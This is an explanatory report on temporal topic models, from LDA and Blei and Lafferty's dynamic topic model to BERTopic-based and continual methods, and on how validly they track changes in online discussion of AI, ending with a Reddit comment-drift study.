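# Tracking the topics of AI discussion over time in social media: temporal topic models and their validity

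## What it means to follow a topic through time

Temporal topic models are statistical methods that find the recurring subjects in a large collection of dated texts and track how much people write about each one, and in what words, over time. Researchers use them when a collection is too big to read. For example, a researcher might have several million dated Reddit posts and want to know what people say about artificial intelligence (AI) and how that has changed, but could read a few thousand posts at most. A topic model sorts all of them by subject without a predefined list. The researcher can then use the dates to chart each subject, which might show posts about AI and jobs increasing while posts about self-driving cars decrease.

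A line on such a chart may rise because people began discussing a subject more, but it may also rise because the researcher's keywords caught more posts, the model grouped the texts differently, or new people joined the platform. Which of these happened is a question of validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users think it measures.

In this report, the corpus is the collection of texts under analysis. A topic is a model's representation of a recurring subject, either as a set of weighted words or as a group of texts. It may not match what a person would call a subject. Topic share is the fraction of a period's texts, or of the words in them, that belongs to a topic.

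### Mixing words and grouping texts

The classic topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, built it on an imaginary account of how texts come into being. A fixed number of topics exists before anyone writes a word. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary: it gives every word a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A genetics topic gives "gene" a high probability and "treasury" a very low one. A document then arises in two steps:

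1. Draw at random the proportions in which the document mixes the topics, for example 70% jobs and 30% chatbots.
2. For each word position, draw a topic according to those proportions, then draw a word from that topic's distribution.

The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, which supplies the proportions in step 1, and from the fact that the topics are latent, meaning that nobody observes them. The probability of finding a word w at any position in a document is a weighted sum over the topics:

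p(w | document) = Σ p(topic | document) × p(w | topic)

Suppose the word "automation" has probability 0.02 in the jobs topic and 0.001 in the chatbot topic. In a post that is 70% jobs and 30% chatbot, each word has a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143 of being "automation".

Nobody writes this way, and the model ignores word order, but it is useful because the process can be run backwards. Given the words, an algorithm searches for topics and proportions that could plausibly have produced them. An exact answer would require a sum over every possible assignment of words to topics. There are far too many to compute, so the software approximates. Blei's *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models* shows the result for 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*, using 100 topics. In an article on how many genes an organism needs to survive, only a handful of topics had any appreciable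 weight, and their top words concerned genetics, evolution, disease and computing. The algorithm could find these topics without labelled articles because words that often appear in the same texts tend to end up in the same topic.

People choose the names of topics. Blei, Ng and Jordan fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press news reports and called one of them "Education" because its top words included "school", "students" and "teachers". The same list contains "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian heads of state, "Manigat" and "Namphy". A chart of the "Education" share in that corpus could therefore rise with news of a coup in Haiti. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

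Newer methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or words so that similar meanings lie close together. A post about layoffs and a post about losing one's job can be close together even if they share almost no words. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) introduced a topic model based on embeddings that many later studies use. A language model first computes an embedding for each document. A second program then reduces the number of dimensions, because in very high-dimensional spaces the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the farthest one, which makes distances uninformative. Finally, a clustering algorithm finds dense groups of documents, each of which is a topic, and leaves out stray documents.

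The words come last. BERTopic joins all the texts of a cluster and gives each word the weight

weight = (count in this cluster) × log(1 + A / count in all clusters)

where A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is common in the cluster and not too common elsewhere. In LDA the word distribution *is* the topic, whereas in BERTopic the topic is a group of texts and the words serve as its caption.

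Whether a model divides a post among topics or assigns it to one affects the charts. Take 1,000 posts, each with 60% of its words on jobs and 40% on chatbots. LDA would ideally report a jobs share of 60%. BERTopic in its basic form assigns each post to a single topic, so it might put all 1,000 in a jobs cluster and report 100%. If later posts are 40% jobs and 60% chatbots, the jobs share falls by 20 points in LDA but could fall to zero in BERTopic. Blei and colleagues considered one topic per document too restrictive for many large collections, and that seems right for news reports. A tweet has less room for several subjects. It also has few words to count, which is why Oliveira and Figueira (2026), in *BERTilda*, favour embeddings for their study of tweets by members of the US Congress.

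### Volume, share and content

"People talk about it more" can mean, among other things, that the number of posts on a topic has grown or that the topic's share of all posts has grown, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts in January, 1,000 of them about AI and jobs, and 30,000 in December, 1,500 of them about AI and jobs. The number of posts on the topic has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

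Both figures are correct. Volume shows how many posts a moderator must handle and how often the subject comes up. Share is closer to what people usually mean by attention because it accounts for the platform's growth. But a falling share does not show that anyone lost interest. The January users may be writing about jobs as much as before, while newcomers who prefer other subjects add 20,000 posts. Shares must also add up to 100%, so a burst of posts on one topic lowers the share of every other topic.

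A topic's trend also depends on the denominator. A researcher who selects posts about AI and models only those measures each topic's share of the AI discussion. If AI grows from 1% to 5% of all posts on a platform while jobs falls from 20% to 10% of the AI posts, the jobs topic's share of the AI discussion halves, but its share of all posts grows from 0.2% to 0.5%.

A topic's content can also change while its volume and share stay the same. This change in content is called topic drift. In *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus* (2026), topics such as politics and conspiracy theories drifted the most, and food and music hardly at all.

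### Whether it is still the same topic

Plotting a topic as a line over time assumes that the topic is the same at the start and end of the period. LDA doesn't help establish this because it ignores the order of documents, so shuffling their dates wouldn't change the topics. Researchers have to account for time in some other way.

The simplest way to follow a topic through time is to fit one model to the whole corpus and sort the results by time window, a period, such as a month, whose texts are analysed together. Grootendorst does this, and then recomputes each topic's words for every window. In Grootendorst's example, a topic about cars, "car" and "vehicle" fit any year, while "Tesla" and "self-driving" suit documents from 2020 but would hardly appear in those from 1990. The method defines the topic as the same one throughout. This is convenient, but the model cannot detect when one subject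 has ended and another has replaced it within the same cluster. Later texts also affect how earlier texts are grouped.

Another way is to fit a separate model to each window and then match the topics, which is called alignment. Without alignment, nothing links topic 7 in March to topic 7 in April except the number. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), which fits BERTopic separately to four collections of scientific abstracts, warns against comparing topic numbers or labels between them. A compromise is the dynamic topic model, in which a topic's word probabilities shift a little from one window to the next.

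Oliveira and Figueira show how much results can depend on the matching rule. Their corpus is 357,896 tweets from 544 congressional accounts, divided into seven-day windows that start three days apart. Their method, BERTilda, links a topic to one in the next window if the average embeddings of the two are similar enough and if enough documents in each topic have their closest match in the other. Fixed rules then determine whether a topic continues, splits, merges with another or disappears. The researchers drew 120 cases from the output, 30 for each outcome, and applied simpler matching rules to them. Of the 120 cases, 48 counted as disappearances when topics were matched by similarity of embeddings alone, compared with 106 when they were matched by similarity of characteristic words alone.

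Three people then judged which topics in neighbouring windows were related. By majority vote, they confirmed 80% of the disappearances under the full method, 42% under embedding similarity and 23% under word similarity. The sampling favours the full method somewhat because the cases came from its output, but this bias is too small to explain how badly word similarity did. Most of the topics that disappeared under word similarity had only changed their vocabulary. The windows also overlap by four days, which makes continuity easier to find than it would be between separate weeks.

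Human judges cannot settle every case either. From mid-April to mid-May, one of the congressional topics moved from Holocaust remembrance to Israel, Hamas and present-day antisemitism. BERTilda labelled the transition unclear and then registered a split between the war and antisemitism on campuses. The topic ended in April for a study of commemoration, but continued for a study of how politicians speak about hatred of Jews. Discussion of AI poses the same difficulty. A topic whose top words were "neural" and "networks" in 2016 may have "ChatGPT" and "prompt" in 2023, and the researcher has to decide, preferably before looking at the chart, whether to treat it as one topic or two.

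### From posts to the public

A claim such as "the public worries more about AI than it used to" depends on a chain of four links:

- the texts chosen have to cover the discussion of AI, and cover it equally well in every period;
- the model's topics have to correspond to the subjects that their labels name;
- the tracking has to keep hold of the same topic over time;
- the people who post have to resemble the public, or differ from it in a way that stays constant.

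A break anywhere is enough to undo the claim, however sound the remaining links.

Topic labels should be treated with more suspicion than they usually are. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) reviews a random sample of 50 studies from outside computer science that applied topic models to text. In 94% of them, researchers used the model to discover categories for people to interpret, and in 64% they used its output to code individual texts, which human coders once did by hand. Hoyle and colleagues point out that human coders were expected to get the same result twice and to agree with each other, and that their categories had to correspond to what they were meant to measure. A model can produce consistent results that agree with those of other coders even if its categories don't measure what they are meant to.

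The danger is greater here than with a questionnaire, as Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) argue in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*. A survey researcher defines a concept and then writes questions for it, whereas a topic model creates categories and sorts the texts into them in one step, leaving the researcher to decide afterwards what concept each category represents. One of their topics, from Facebook posts by US senators, had top words such as "health", "care", "access" and "services". It might be about healthcare or about reproductive rights, and a finding that women in the Senate post more about it would mean something quite different in each case. Yet of the 20 articles using topic models that they reviewed from three leading political science journals, over half gave readers no evidence of what the topics meant except lists of words.

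*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapts the error accounting of survey research to studies that use posts to draw conclusions about people. It separates errors of measurement, which arise when posts are a poor guide to the concept, from errors of representation, which arise when a platform's users are a poor guide to the population. Posts can't be treated as respondents, because one person can write hundreds and some accounts belong to organisations or automated programs. A constant bias would do limited harm to a trend, since it would affect both the start and the end. But the difference between a platform's users and everyone else can change over time, which shifts the trend even if nobody's views have changed.

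An early study of AI coverage illustrates all four links. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to rate each one for relevance, for optimism or pessimism, and for a set of hopes and concerns. The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, reached its low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. According to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, the 2016 share was more than four times the 2009 share. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The percentage of AI articles that expressed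 fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level.

The rise after 2009 is too steep to be due to chance, but the keywords can't show whether coverage of the technology grew. If journalists began to write "AI" where they had written "software" or "speech recognition", the line would go up even if coverage stayed the same. The evidence for the finding about loss of control is weaker. Only 231 passages in thirty years mentioned it, about eight a year, and one worker's vote was enough to apply a label. Fast and Horvitz tested that rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the true cases.

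Fast and Horvitz defined the categories of hopes and concerns themselves instead of using a topic model. "Loss of control" therefore meant the same thing in 1988 and in 2015, but their method could not detect a concern they had not thought to list. The meaning of "AI" in the newspaper did change. The keywords most closely tied to AI articles included space weapons in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s and driverless vehicles after 2010, so the single line for AI coverage combines articles about very different machines.

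To see whether the trend held beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Mentions of loss of control became more common there too. They call this "some evidence" that the result generalises, which is about right, because Reddit users read the news, so the two sources are not independent, and the posts cover only the last few years of the thirty-year newspaper record. Repeated opinion polls would have tested more directly whether the trend held among the public, but the AI polls that Fast and Horvitz could cite were all recent, and none had followed opinion over time.

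## The dynamic topic model and the archive of Science

Fast and Horvitz saw the vocabulary of AI coverage move from space weapons to chess to driverless vehicles. A topic model that fixes each topic's words for the whole period has to blend such stages together or split them into separate topics. The dynamic topic model avoids this by letting each topic's words change gradually. Blei and Lafferty (2006), in *Dynamic Topic Models*, developed it for the archive of the journal *Science*. Their example is two articles on the brain, from 1903 and 1991, that may belong to the same line of research even though neuroscience changed greatly between them.

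### How a topic moves from year to year

The model divides the corpus into periods, such as years, with the same number of topics in each. Within a period it works much like LDA, but it adds a link between periods.

Each word has a score in each topic, which can be any positive or negative number. From one period to the next, every score takes a random step drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve:

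β(t, k, w) = β(t−1, k, w) + a step with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here β(t, k, w) is the score of word w in topic k in period t. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(w | topic k, period t) = exp(β(t, k, w)) / Σ exp(β(t, k, v))

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Blei and Lafferty let scores change over time instead of probabilities because the Dirichlet distribution used in LDA is hard to chain through time. Gaussian steps can follow one another indefinitely, and the softmax always turns the resulting scores into valid probabilities.

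The step size σ, the standard deviation of a step, controls how fast vocabulary can change. With a step size of 0.1, a typical step multiplies or divides the probability of a rare word by about 1.1. The popularity of the topics follows the same kind of path:

α(t) = α(t−1) + a step with mean 0 and variance δ²

For each document, the model draws one number per topic from a Gaussian centred on α(t), and a softmax turns these numbers into the document's topic proportions.

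These links keep the topics aligned from year to year. Topic 7 in 1951 continues topic 7 in 1950 because its scores started from the 1950 scores, so researchers don't have to match topics afterwards, as they would if they clustered each month separately.

### Fitting the model

As with LDA, the program infers the topics from the texts and can only approximate the answer. In this model, that is because Gaussian steps and word counts do not combine into a formula that a computer can evaluate. Blei and Lafferty therefore used variational inference, in which they chose a simpler family of probability distributions and adjusted its settings to get as close as possible to the exact answer.

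For the topics, those settings are imaginary measurements of each word's score in each year. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, turns the measurements into a path. It first runs forward through time:

estimate(t) = g × estimate(t−1) + (1 − g) × measurement(t)

The weight g lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller σ² brings it closer to 1, so the past counts for more. A second pass runs backwards and revises each year's estimate using later years. The program alternates between improving the measurements and improving the documents' topic proportions until the fit stops getting better.

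Because of the backward pass, the estimate for 1950 depends partly on articles from 1951 and later. The result can also depend on the model's starting values. *Dynamic Topic Modeling with a Higher-Order Hypergraphical Representation* (2026) compared methods on papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and found the dynamic topic model and LDA more sensitive to starting values than the method it proposes.

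### A century of Science

Blei and Lafferty took 250 articles from each year between 1881 and 1999, 30,000 in all, with about 7.5 million words. The texts were machine-read scans from the JSTOR archive. *Modeling Science* (Blei, 2008) describes the scanned archive as having no reliable punctuation, metadata or references, so the model could use little beyond words and years. Reducing words to their stems and removing function words and rare terms left a vocabulary of 15,955 terms. They fitted 20 topics in about four hours on a laptop.

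One topic followed physics. Its top words in 1881 were "force", "energy" and "motion". "Atom" entered the top ten by 1910 and "electron" by 1920, but "quantum" appeared only in the list for 2000, where the top three words were "state", "energy" and "electron". Because the study drew equal samples from every year, it can show only how the topics' shares and words changed, not how much the journal grew.

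Blei and Lafferty fitted the dynamic model to all articles up to a given year and measured how probable it made the next year's articles. They compared it with two static models, one fitted to the same articles and one to only the most recent year's, and repeated the test at five-year intervals across the twentieth century. The dynamic model always predicted better than both static models. All three predicted worse as the century went on, which Blei and Lafferty tentatively put down to scientific language becoming more specialised.

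The test supports the idea that recent vocabulary predicts the next year's words better than vocabulary averaged over a century, and that older articles still help. It is weaker evidence about any single topic, because a model can predict the next year's words well even if one of its 20 topics mixes two subjects. Blei and Lafferty did not have readers check whether the physics topic covered physics equally well in 1890 and 1990.

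### A sudden jump in numbers

Scientific vocabulary mostly changes slowly, and discussion of AI often does not. Suppose that "chatbot" makes up 0.1% of the words in a topic one month and 5% the next, after the release of a popular product. If the other words keep their proportions to one another, the score of "chatbot" has to rise by the change in its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p):

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −2.944 + 6.907 ≈ 3.96

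With a step size of 0.1, the default in *Timeline* (Ahmed and Xing, 2012), this jump is about 40 standard deviations. *The Dynamic Embedded Topic Model* (Dieng, Ruiz and Blei, 2019) follows Blei and Lafferty in setting the variance to 0.005, which makes the step size about 0.07 and the jump 56 standard deviations.

The model can still make the jump, but the quantity that the fitting program maximises includes a penalty equal to the sum of the squared steps divided by 2σ². With a step size σ of 0.1, the penalty is about 785 for a single step of 3.96 and about 78 in total for ten equal steps of 0.396. Spreading the rise over several months therefore gives a higher value, as long as the estimates do not stray too far from the actual word counts.

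How far the rise spreads depends on the amount of text. Take a topic with 3,000 words a month, which is roughly what an average topic had per year in the *Science* study. If "chatbot" stays at 5% after the release, the path with the best balance between penalty and fit looks like this:

| Month | Actual frequency | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 months before | 0.1% | 0.7% |
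| 1 month before | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Month of release | 5% | 3.0% |
| 1 month after | 5% | 4.2% |
| 2 months after | 5% | 4.6% |

A reader of the smoothed line would wrongly conclude that talk of chatbots had been building for months before the product came out. The estimate before the release is many times too high because, at a rate of 0.1%, 3,000 words contain only about three uses of "chatbot", and so few uses have little effect on the estimate when the penalty is in the hundreds.

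With 100,000 words a month, the same calculation gives 0.3% for the last month before the release and 4.7% for the month of the release, which is close to the truth. Blei and Lafferty showed something similar when they smoothed the yearly frequencies of "Darwin", "Einstein" and "moon" across the whole journal, without dividing the words among topics. The curves lost their small fluctuations but kept their sharp peaks. A gradual rise in a small topic deserves more suspicion, but it is easy to check by plotting the word's raw monthly frequency next to the model's estimate.

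A larger step size would let a topic's words change suddenly, but it also lets the topic turn into a different one. Ahmed and Xing tested different variances in their own model, which changes a topic's words over time in the same way. At a variance of 1, the topics became incoherent over time and only five to seven remained. At 0.0001, the words hardly changed at all. The best value was 0.01, and setting the variance too low did less harm than setting it too high.

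*Continuous Time Dynamic Topic Models* (2012) points out that Blei and Lafferty's model treats all articles from the same year as interchangeable, so the length of the period largely determines how fine a change it can detect. The paper replaces yearly steps with Brownian motion, a random path in continuous time whose expected spread grows with the time elapsed. A topic can then change more between texts six months apart than between texts from the same week. *Scalable Generalized Dynamic Topic Models*, by Jähnichen, Wenzel and colleagues (2018), allows other kinds of path, including paths for topics with a long memory and topics concentrated around an event.

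### Subjects that begin and end

A model with 20 topics in 1999 also has 20 topics in 1881, each with a word distribution for every year. A subject that did not exist in 1881 can enter in two ways. The model may keep a topic for it from the start, with a share close to zero, and the backward pass fills in vocabulary from later years where the topic has almost no text. Or the model may reuse a topic whose old subject is disappearing and shift its words towards the new subject, which makes the new subject look like drift in an existing topic. Shares also move in Gaussian steps, so the model penalizes a subject's sudden rise to a tenth of the corpus just as it penalizes the sudden appearance of a new word.

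Blei and Lafferty saw this limit and called modeling how topics appear and disappear perhaps the most promising extension of their work. Splits and mergers are hard to model for a similar reason. According to *Recurrent Coupled Topic Modeling over Sequential Documents* (2021), most dynamic topic models make a topic depend only on its own past, so it cannot inherit words from two predecessors. *Dynamic Topic Modeling for Cross-Corpus Temporal Analysis* (2026) describes a later neural model that allows topics to branch and merge. Oliveira and Figueira write that in most such models these events remain implicit or need interpretation afterwards.

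Ahmed and Xing's infinite dynamic topic model drops the fixed number. When the model assigns a group of words in a document to a topic, it can choose an existing topic or start a new one. The chance of an existing topic is proportional to its use in the current period plus a fading memory of earlier use:

memory = Σ exp(−d/λ) × (use d periods ago)

With Ahmed and Xing's default of λ = 0.5, a topic's use one year earlier is weighted at 13.5% and its use two years earlier at 1.8%. A topic dies after going unused for a set number of periods, four by default. A new topic can start with a large share.

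In a simulation with eight topics over 20 periods, the model found the topics' words and the periods in which they began and ended. This test was easy because the vocabulary had only 16 words, each topic used four of them, and the texts came from the same kind of process that the model assumes. Ahmed and Xing then applied the model to 1,740 papers from the machine learning conference NIPS, from 1987 to 1999. A topic on kernel methods, a family of learning techniques, already had a substantial share when it appeared in 1996, and the three papers with the most weight on it that year were the ones that had introduced the subject at the conference. The model also predicted better than the dynamic topic model on papers set aside for testing.

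But the births of topics depend on the model's settings. When Ahmed and Xing raised λ to 6, so that old topics stayed popular for longer, some topics never appeared. One was independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, which the model treated as a continuation of related topics. A birth date from such a model is therefore worth reporting only if it holds under other reasonable values of λ.

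### Fixed words and exact dates

Wang and McCallum (2006), in *Topics over Time*, objected to letting a topic's words change at all. A corpus might connect birds with aerodynamics in its early texts, aerodynamics with heat in later ones, and heat with quantum mechanics in the last. A topic could then drift from birds to quantum mechanics, and a reader might mistake the two for stages of one subject.

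In their model a topic keeps the same words throughout. The history of medicine then appears as a decline in topics about blood-letting and a rise in topics about MRI scans, while a topic about patients carries on. Each topic also has a curve over dates, a Beta distribution, with the whole timespan rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

density at time t ∝ t^(a−1) × (1−t)^(b−1)

The numbers a and b determine whether the curve rises, falls or peaks partway through. The model uses exact dates, so nobody has to choose a window length. To assign a word to a topic, the program multiplies three quantities: how much the document uses the topic, how probable the word is in the topic, and the height of the topic's curve at the document's date.

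Wang and McCallum tested Topics over Time on 208 State of the Union addresses by US presidents, from 1790 to 2002. LDA mixed the Mexican-American War of the 1840s with parts of the First World War, because both involve words about war. Topics over Time produced a topic confined to the years around the Mexican-American War. It also predicted the year of an address correctly 19% of the time, compared with 10% for LDA.

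The sharper peaks are partly a product of the model, which uses the dates to help group words into topics. This is useful for separating two wars 70 years apart, but it would be a drawback if people voiced the same worry about AI and jobs in 2016 and again in 2023, because the model might assign the two waves to different topics. A Beta curve also cannot have two separate peaks within the period, so it cannot accurately represent a subject that surges twice and is quiet before, between and after.

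### Moving related words together

In Blei and Lafferty's model, every word takes its own step. "Chatbot" and "chatbots" move independently, and the model has to establish the rise of each from its own counts. Dieng and colleagues placed words and topics in one embedding space instead. Each word has a fixed embedding ρ, each topic has an embedding α that moves in Gaussian steps, and a word is probable in a topic when the two point in similar directions:

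p(w | topic k, period t) ∝ exp(ρ(w) · α(k, t))

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. When a topic moves towards "chatbot", similar words also become more probable, which helps with rare words. The embeddings also loosen the limit on jumps somewhat, because a step changes a word's score in proportion to the length of the word's embedding. For an embedding of length 5, a step size of 0.07 per dimension gives a typical change in score of about 0.35, so a rise of 3.96 would be 11 standard deviations instead of 56.

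In transcripts of United Nations debates from 1970 to 2015, the model found a climate topic that moved from the ozone layer in the 1990s to global warming and emissions. Dieng and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen words, to compare it with the classic model on three corpora. A perplexity of 2,000 corresponds to guessing among 2,000 equally likely words, so lower is better. The new model scored 1,971 on the UN debates, against 2,394 for the classic model, and 4,121 against 4,324 on abstracts in computational linguistics. On *Science* articles from the 1990s, the classic model was clearly better, with 3,601 against 4,206.

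Coherence is a score for how well a topic's top words belong together, based here on how often they occur in the same documents. The classic model scored higher on two of the three corpora. The new model's topics were more varied on all three, and it took less than six hours to fit, compared with almost two days for the classic model.

Dieng and colleagues also refitted the classic model with a faster, more modern algorithm, and its perplexity on *Science* worsened from 3,601 to 8,377. The change of algorithm affected perplexity more than the change of model did. In later tests on five corpora spread over time, Fittschen, Xia and colleagues found in *Dynamic Embedded Topic Models* (2025) that several implementation choices had no consistent effect on performance. They prioritized larger vocabularies and more flexible time intervals, since historical texts are unevenly spread over the years.

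### Covid in 2017

Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic Topics in Chain-Free Fashion by Evolution-Tracking Contrastive Learning*, show two faults that can arise when a model links topics too tightly. In *New York Times* articles, a topic for 2017 had "coronavirus" and "covid" among its top words, more than two years before the pandemic. Three topics for 2015 overlapped heavily, with "president" and "trump" recurring among their top words. One of the three also contained "impeachment", which also seems to come from later years. Wu and colleagues attribute both faults to the chain of steps, which makes a topic's vocabulary more similar across periods but does nothing to keep topics distinct within a period.

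Their model has no chain of probabilities. It gives every topic an embedding in every period and trains these embeddings with three kinds of pressure, alongside the usual aim of reproducing the texts:

- It pulls a topic towards its own position in the previous period.
- It pushes different topics in the same period away from each other.
- It pushes topics away from words that rank among the period's top words but never occur in its texts.

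The name "chain-free" promises a little too much, since the first pressure still ties each topic to its predecessor.

Wu and colleagues compared the chain-free model with six others on five corpora, using 50 topics and averaging five runs. They measured coherence and diversity, which here is the proportion of top words that belong to only one topic and occur in the period. Higher scores are better on both measures, and the chain-free model had the highest on every corpus. On NeurIPS papers (the conference formerly called NIPS), its coherence was 0.581, against 0.452 for the classic dynamic topic model, and its diversity was 0.846 against 0.456. On the UN debates, its coherence was 0.502 against 0.434, and its diversity was 0.799 against 0.238.

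Much of this advantage is circular. The diversity score is higher when topics share fewer words, and training pushes topics apart. The coherence score uses only texts from the topic's own period, and training removes words that those texts lack. When Wu and colleagues switched off the removal of absent words, coherence on the UN debates fell to 0.417, below the classic model's score. When they instead deleted the absent words from the finished topics, it rose to 0.472. The comparison does not include the classic model with the same deletion, which would have been a fairer baseline.

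A test that the training did not target gives better evidence. The *New York Times* articles carry section labels such as "Arts" and "Health", and the chain-free model's topic proportions predicted these labels more accurately than any rival's did. This suggests that the model sorts articles well by subject, but it does not test whether the dates of change are right. Removing absent words would not help in the chatbot example either, because "chatbot" already occurred at 0.1% before the release, so there would be no reason to exclude it from the earlier months.

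### Adding texts as they arrive

All the models so far need the whole corpus at the start. If a researcher adds a new month of posts to the classic model and fits it again, the estimates for earlier months can change too. James, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Neural Topic Model*, process one period at a time. The model keeps a set of global topics. For each new period it learns local topics, which are the global ones plus an adjustment, and then updates the global set:

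global topics = (1 − r) × old global topics + r × local topics

The weight r shrinks as periods accumulate, from 0.62 for the first period to 0.19 for the tenth with the settings James and colleagues chose. Later texts never alter an earlier period's local topics, so a jump in the use of "chatbot" could not affect the local topics for the months before it.

James and colleagues compared five models on six corpora, using 50 topics and averaging the results of three runs. They measured topic quality by multiplying coherence by diversity and adjusting for the number of topics. Higher scores are better.

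| Corpus | Classic dynamic topic model | BERTopic by period | Continual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | 0.095 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| *New York Times* | 0.116 | 0.082 | 0.173 |
| UN debates | 0.091 | 0.024 | 0.074 |
| NASA tweets | 0.019 | 0.096 | −0.006 |
| Preprint abstracts | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| Computer science articles | 0.097 | 0.086 | 0.115 |

According to the paper's abstract, the new continual model was "consistently" ahead, but with 50 topics the classic model, then nearly twenty years old, produced better topics on three of the six corpora. With 20 topics, the continual model was ahead on every corpus except the tweets.

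James and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the following period. The continual model had lower perplexity than the dynamic embedded topic model on five corpora and higher perplexity on the computer science articles. Over 20 runs, the differences on the tweets and the preprint abstracts were too small to rule out chance.

The classic model's results in this test are hard to believe. Its perplexity on the UN debates was about 10,900, whereas a model that gave each of the 6,365 words in the vocabulary the same probability would score 6,365. The classic model also did worse than such a model on the other five corpora. Dieng and colleagues had obtained 2,394 for it on a version of the UN debates with nearly twice the vocabulary, although they predicted the second half of each document from the first, which is easier. One possible cause is the variance of the topic chain,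 which James and colleagues gave as 10. If this variance means the same as σ², it is 2,000 times the value that Dieng and colleagues used and far into the range where Ahmed and Xing saw topics lose coherence.

Published rankings of these models are thus a poor guide to which one will work on a new corpus. On the UN debates, the dynamic embedded topic model scored slightly higher than the classic one for topic quality in its creators' test (0.081 to 0.080) but much lower in James and colleagues' test (−0.043 to 0.091). Most of these comparisons also used texts unlike posts about AI. The only social media corpus among them is the set of 9,703 NASA tweets, on which BERTopic did best. James and colleagues caution that their own model may miss rapid shifts in social media and news.

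## Topic drift in 12.7 billion Reddit comments

Models descended from Blei and Lafferty's estimate topics and how they change at the same time, and most assume that a topic's words change smoothly. Clustering embeddings month by month and then aligning the clusters does not require this assumption. Morse, Runfola and Ford (2026), in *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus*, used this method on 12.7 billion Reddit comments posted between 2006 and 2022. They concluded that politically and socially contentious topics drifted in a consistent direction, while music and sports stayed where they were. Their table supports only part of that conclusion, and the statistical test behind it cannot work as the paper describes.

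### Clustering before or after dividing by date

BERTopic, which clusters the whole corpus before it looks at the dates, describes a cluster in a given period by giving each word the weight

weight in period = (count in this cluster and period) × log(1 + A / count in all clusters)

The second factor was already computed for the whole corpus, so the program only has to recount words for each period. An optional smoothing step averages a period's weights with those of the period before. Grootendorst compared BERTopic with the classic dynamic topic model on 44,253 tweets by Donald Trump and on United Nations debates. BERTopic's word lists were more coherent on both (0.079 against 0.009, and 0.231 against 0.173), and smoothing made almost no difference. But these scores rate the word lists one period at a time, so they don't show whether a cluster's 2009 and 2020 tweets concern the same subject.

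Rahimi, Constantin and colleagues (2023) object in *ANTM* that documents can end up in the same global cluster even though they belong to different topics within their own period. Their method divides the corpus into overlapping time frames, for instance three-year frames that share one year. Like BERTopic, it reduces the dimensions of the embeddings with UMAP and finds dense clusters with HDBSCAN, but it uses a variant of UMAP that keeps coordinates comparable across frames. It runs HDBSCAN in each frame, then again on the centres of the resulting clusters to join clusters from different frames into one evolving topic.

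On 168,000 computer science abstracts from 2000 to 2020, ANTM produced 100 evolving topics and BERTopic produced 500 global ones. ANTM's coherence was between 66% and 70% in every time frame, while BERTopic and the classic model stayed below 63%. BERTopic's topics were slightly more varied.

The joining step is harder to judge. In *New York Times* articles, one of ANTM's topics had words about Boko Haram and Nigeria in 2015, ISIS and Baghdad in 2016, and the Taliban and Kabul from 2017 to 2019. That is a reasonable single topic for someone studying coverage of terrorism, but someone studying coverage of Nigeria would want it to end in 2015. Rahimi and colleagues left measuring alignment quality to future work, so their scores don't measure whether the method joins the right clusters.

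How much change a researcher finds may also depend on whether they split the data by time before or after fitting topics. In *Experimental Evaluation of Dynamic Topic Modeling Algorithms*, Onah, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 107,011 German-language tweets about Covid-19. BERTopic gave the best topic quality. Top2Vec, a similar clustering method fitted separately to each time slice, showed high topic evolution. Some of that evolution could come from the refitting, since separate runs seldom draw the same boundaries between topics.

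### From comments to paths

Morse and colleagues follow ANTM's order, with changes that let the method cope with billions of comments.

They first turned every comment into 384 numbers with a small language model, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*. They used the same model for every month, so identical comments from 2008 and 2022 get identical numbers, and different months can be compared directly. The drawback is that the model doesn't adapt as language changes. According to its Hugging Face description, 726 million of the 1.17 billion text pairs in its training data came from Reddit comments posted from 2015 to 2018, before the word "covid" existed. The model should therefore suit Reddit well, but comments from 2016 better than those from 2007 or 2022.

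Next they used k-means to divide the comments from each of the 204 months into 50 clusters. The algorithm starts from 50 points, assigns every comment to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its comments, and repeats until the points stop moving. Unlike HDBSCAN, which can leave comments out, k-means puts every comment in a cluster, including spam and one-word replies.

The number 50 came from a plot for April 2017, in which the average squared distance between a comment and its cluster's centre fell quickly up to about 50 clusters and slowly after that. For a given number of clusters, this distance was about the same in every month from 2009 onwards. That is a fair reason to use one number throughout, though it doesn't show that people on Reddit discuss 50 subjects.

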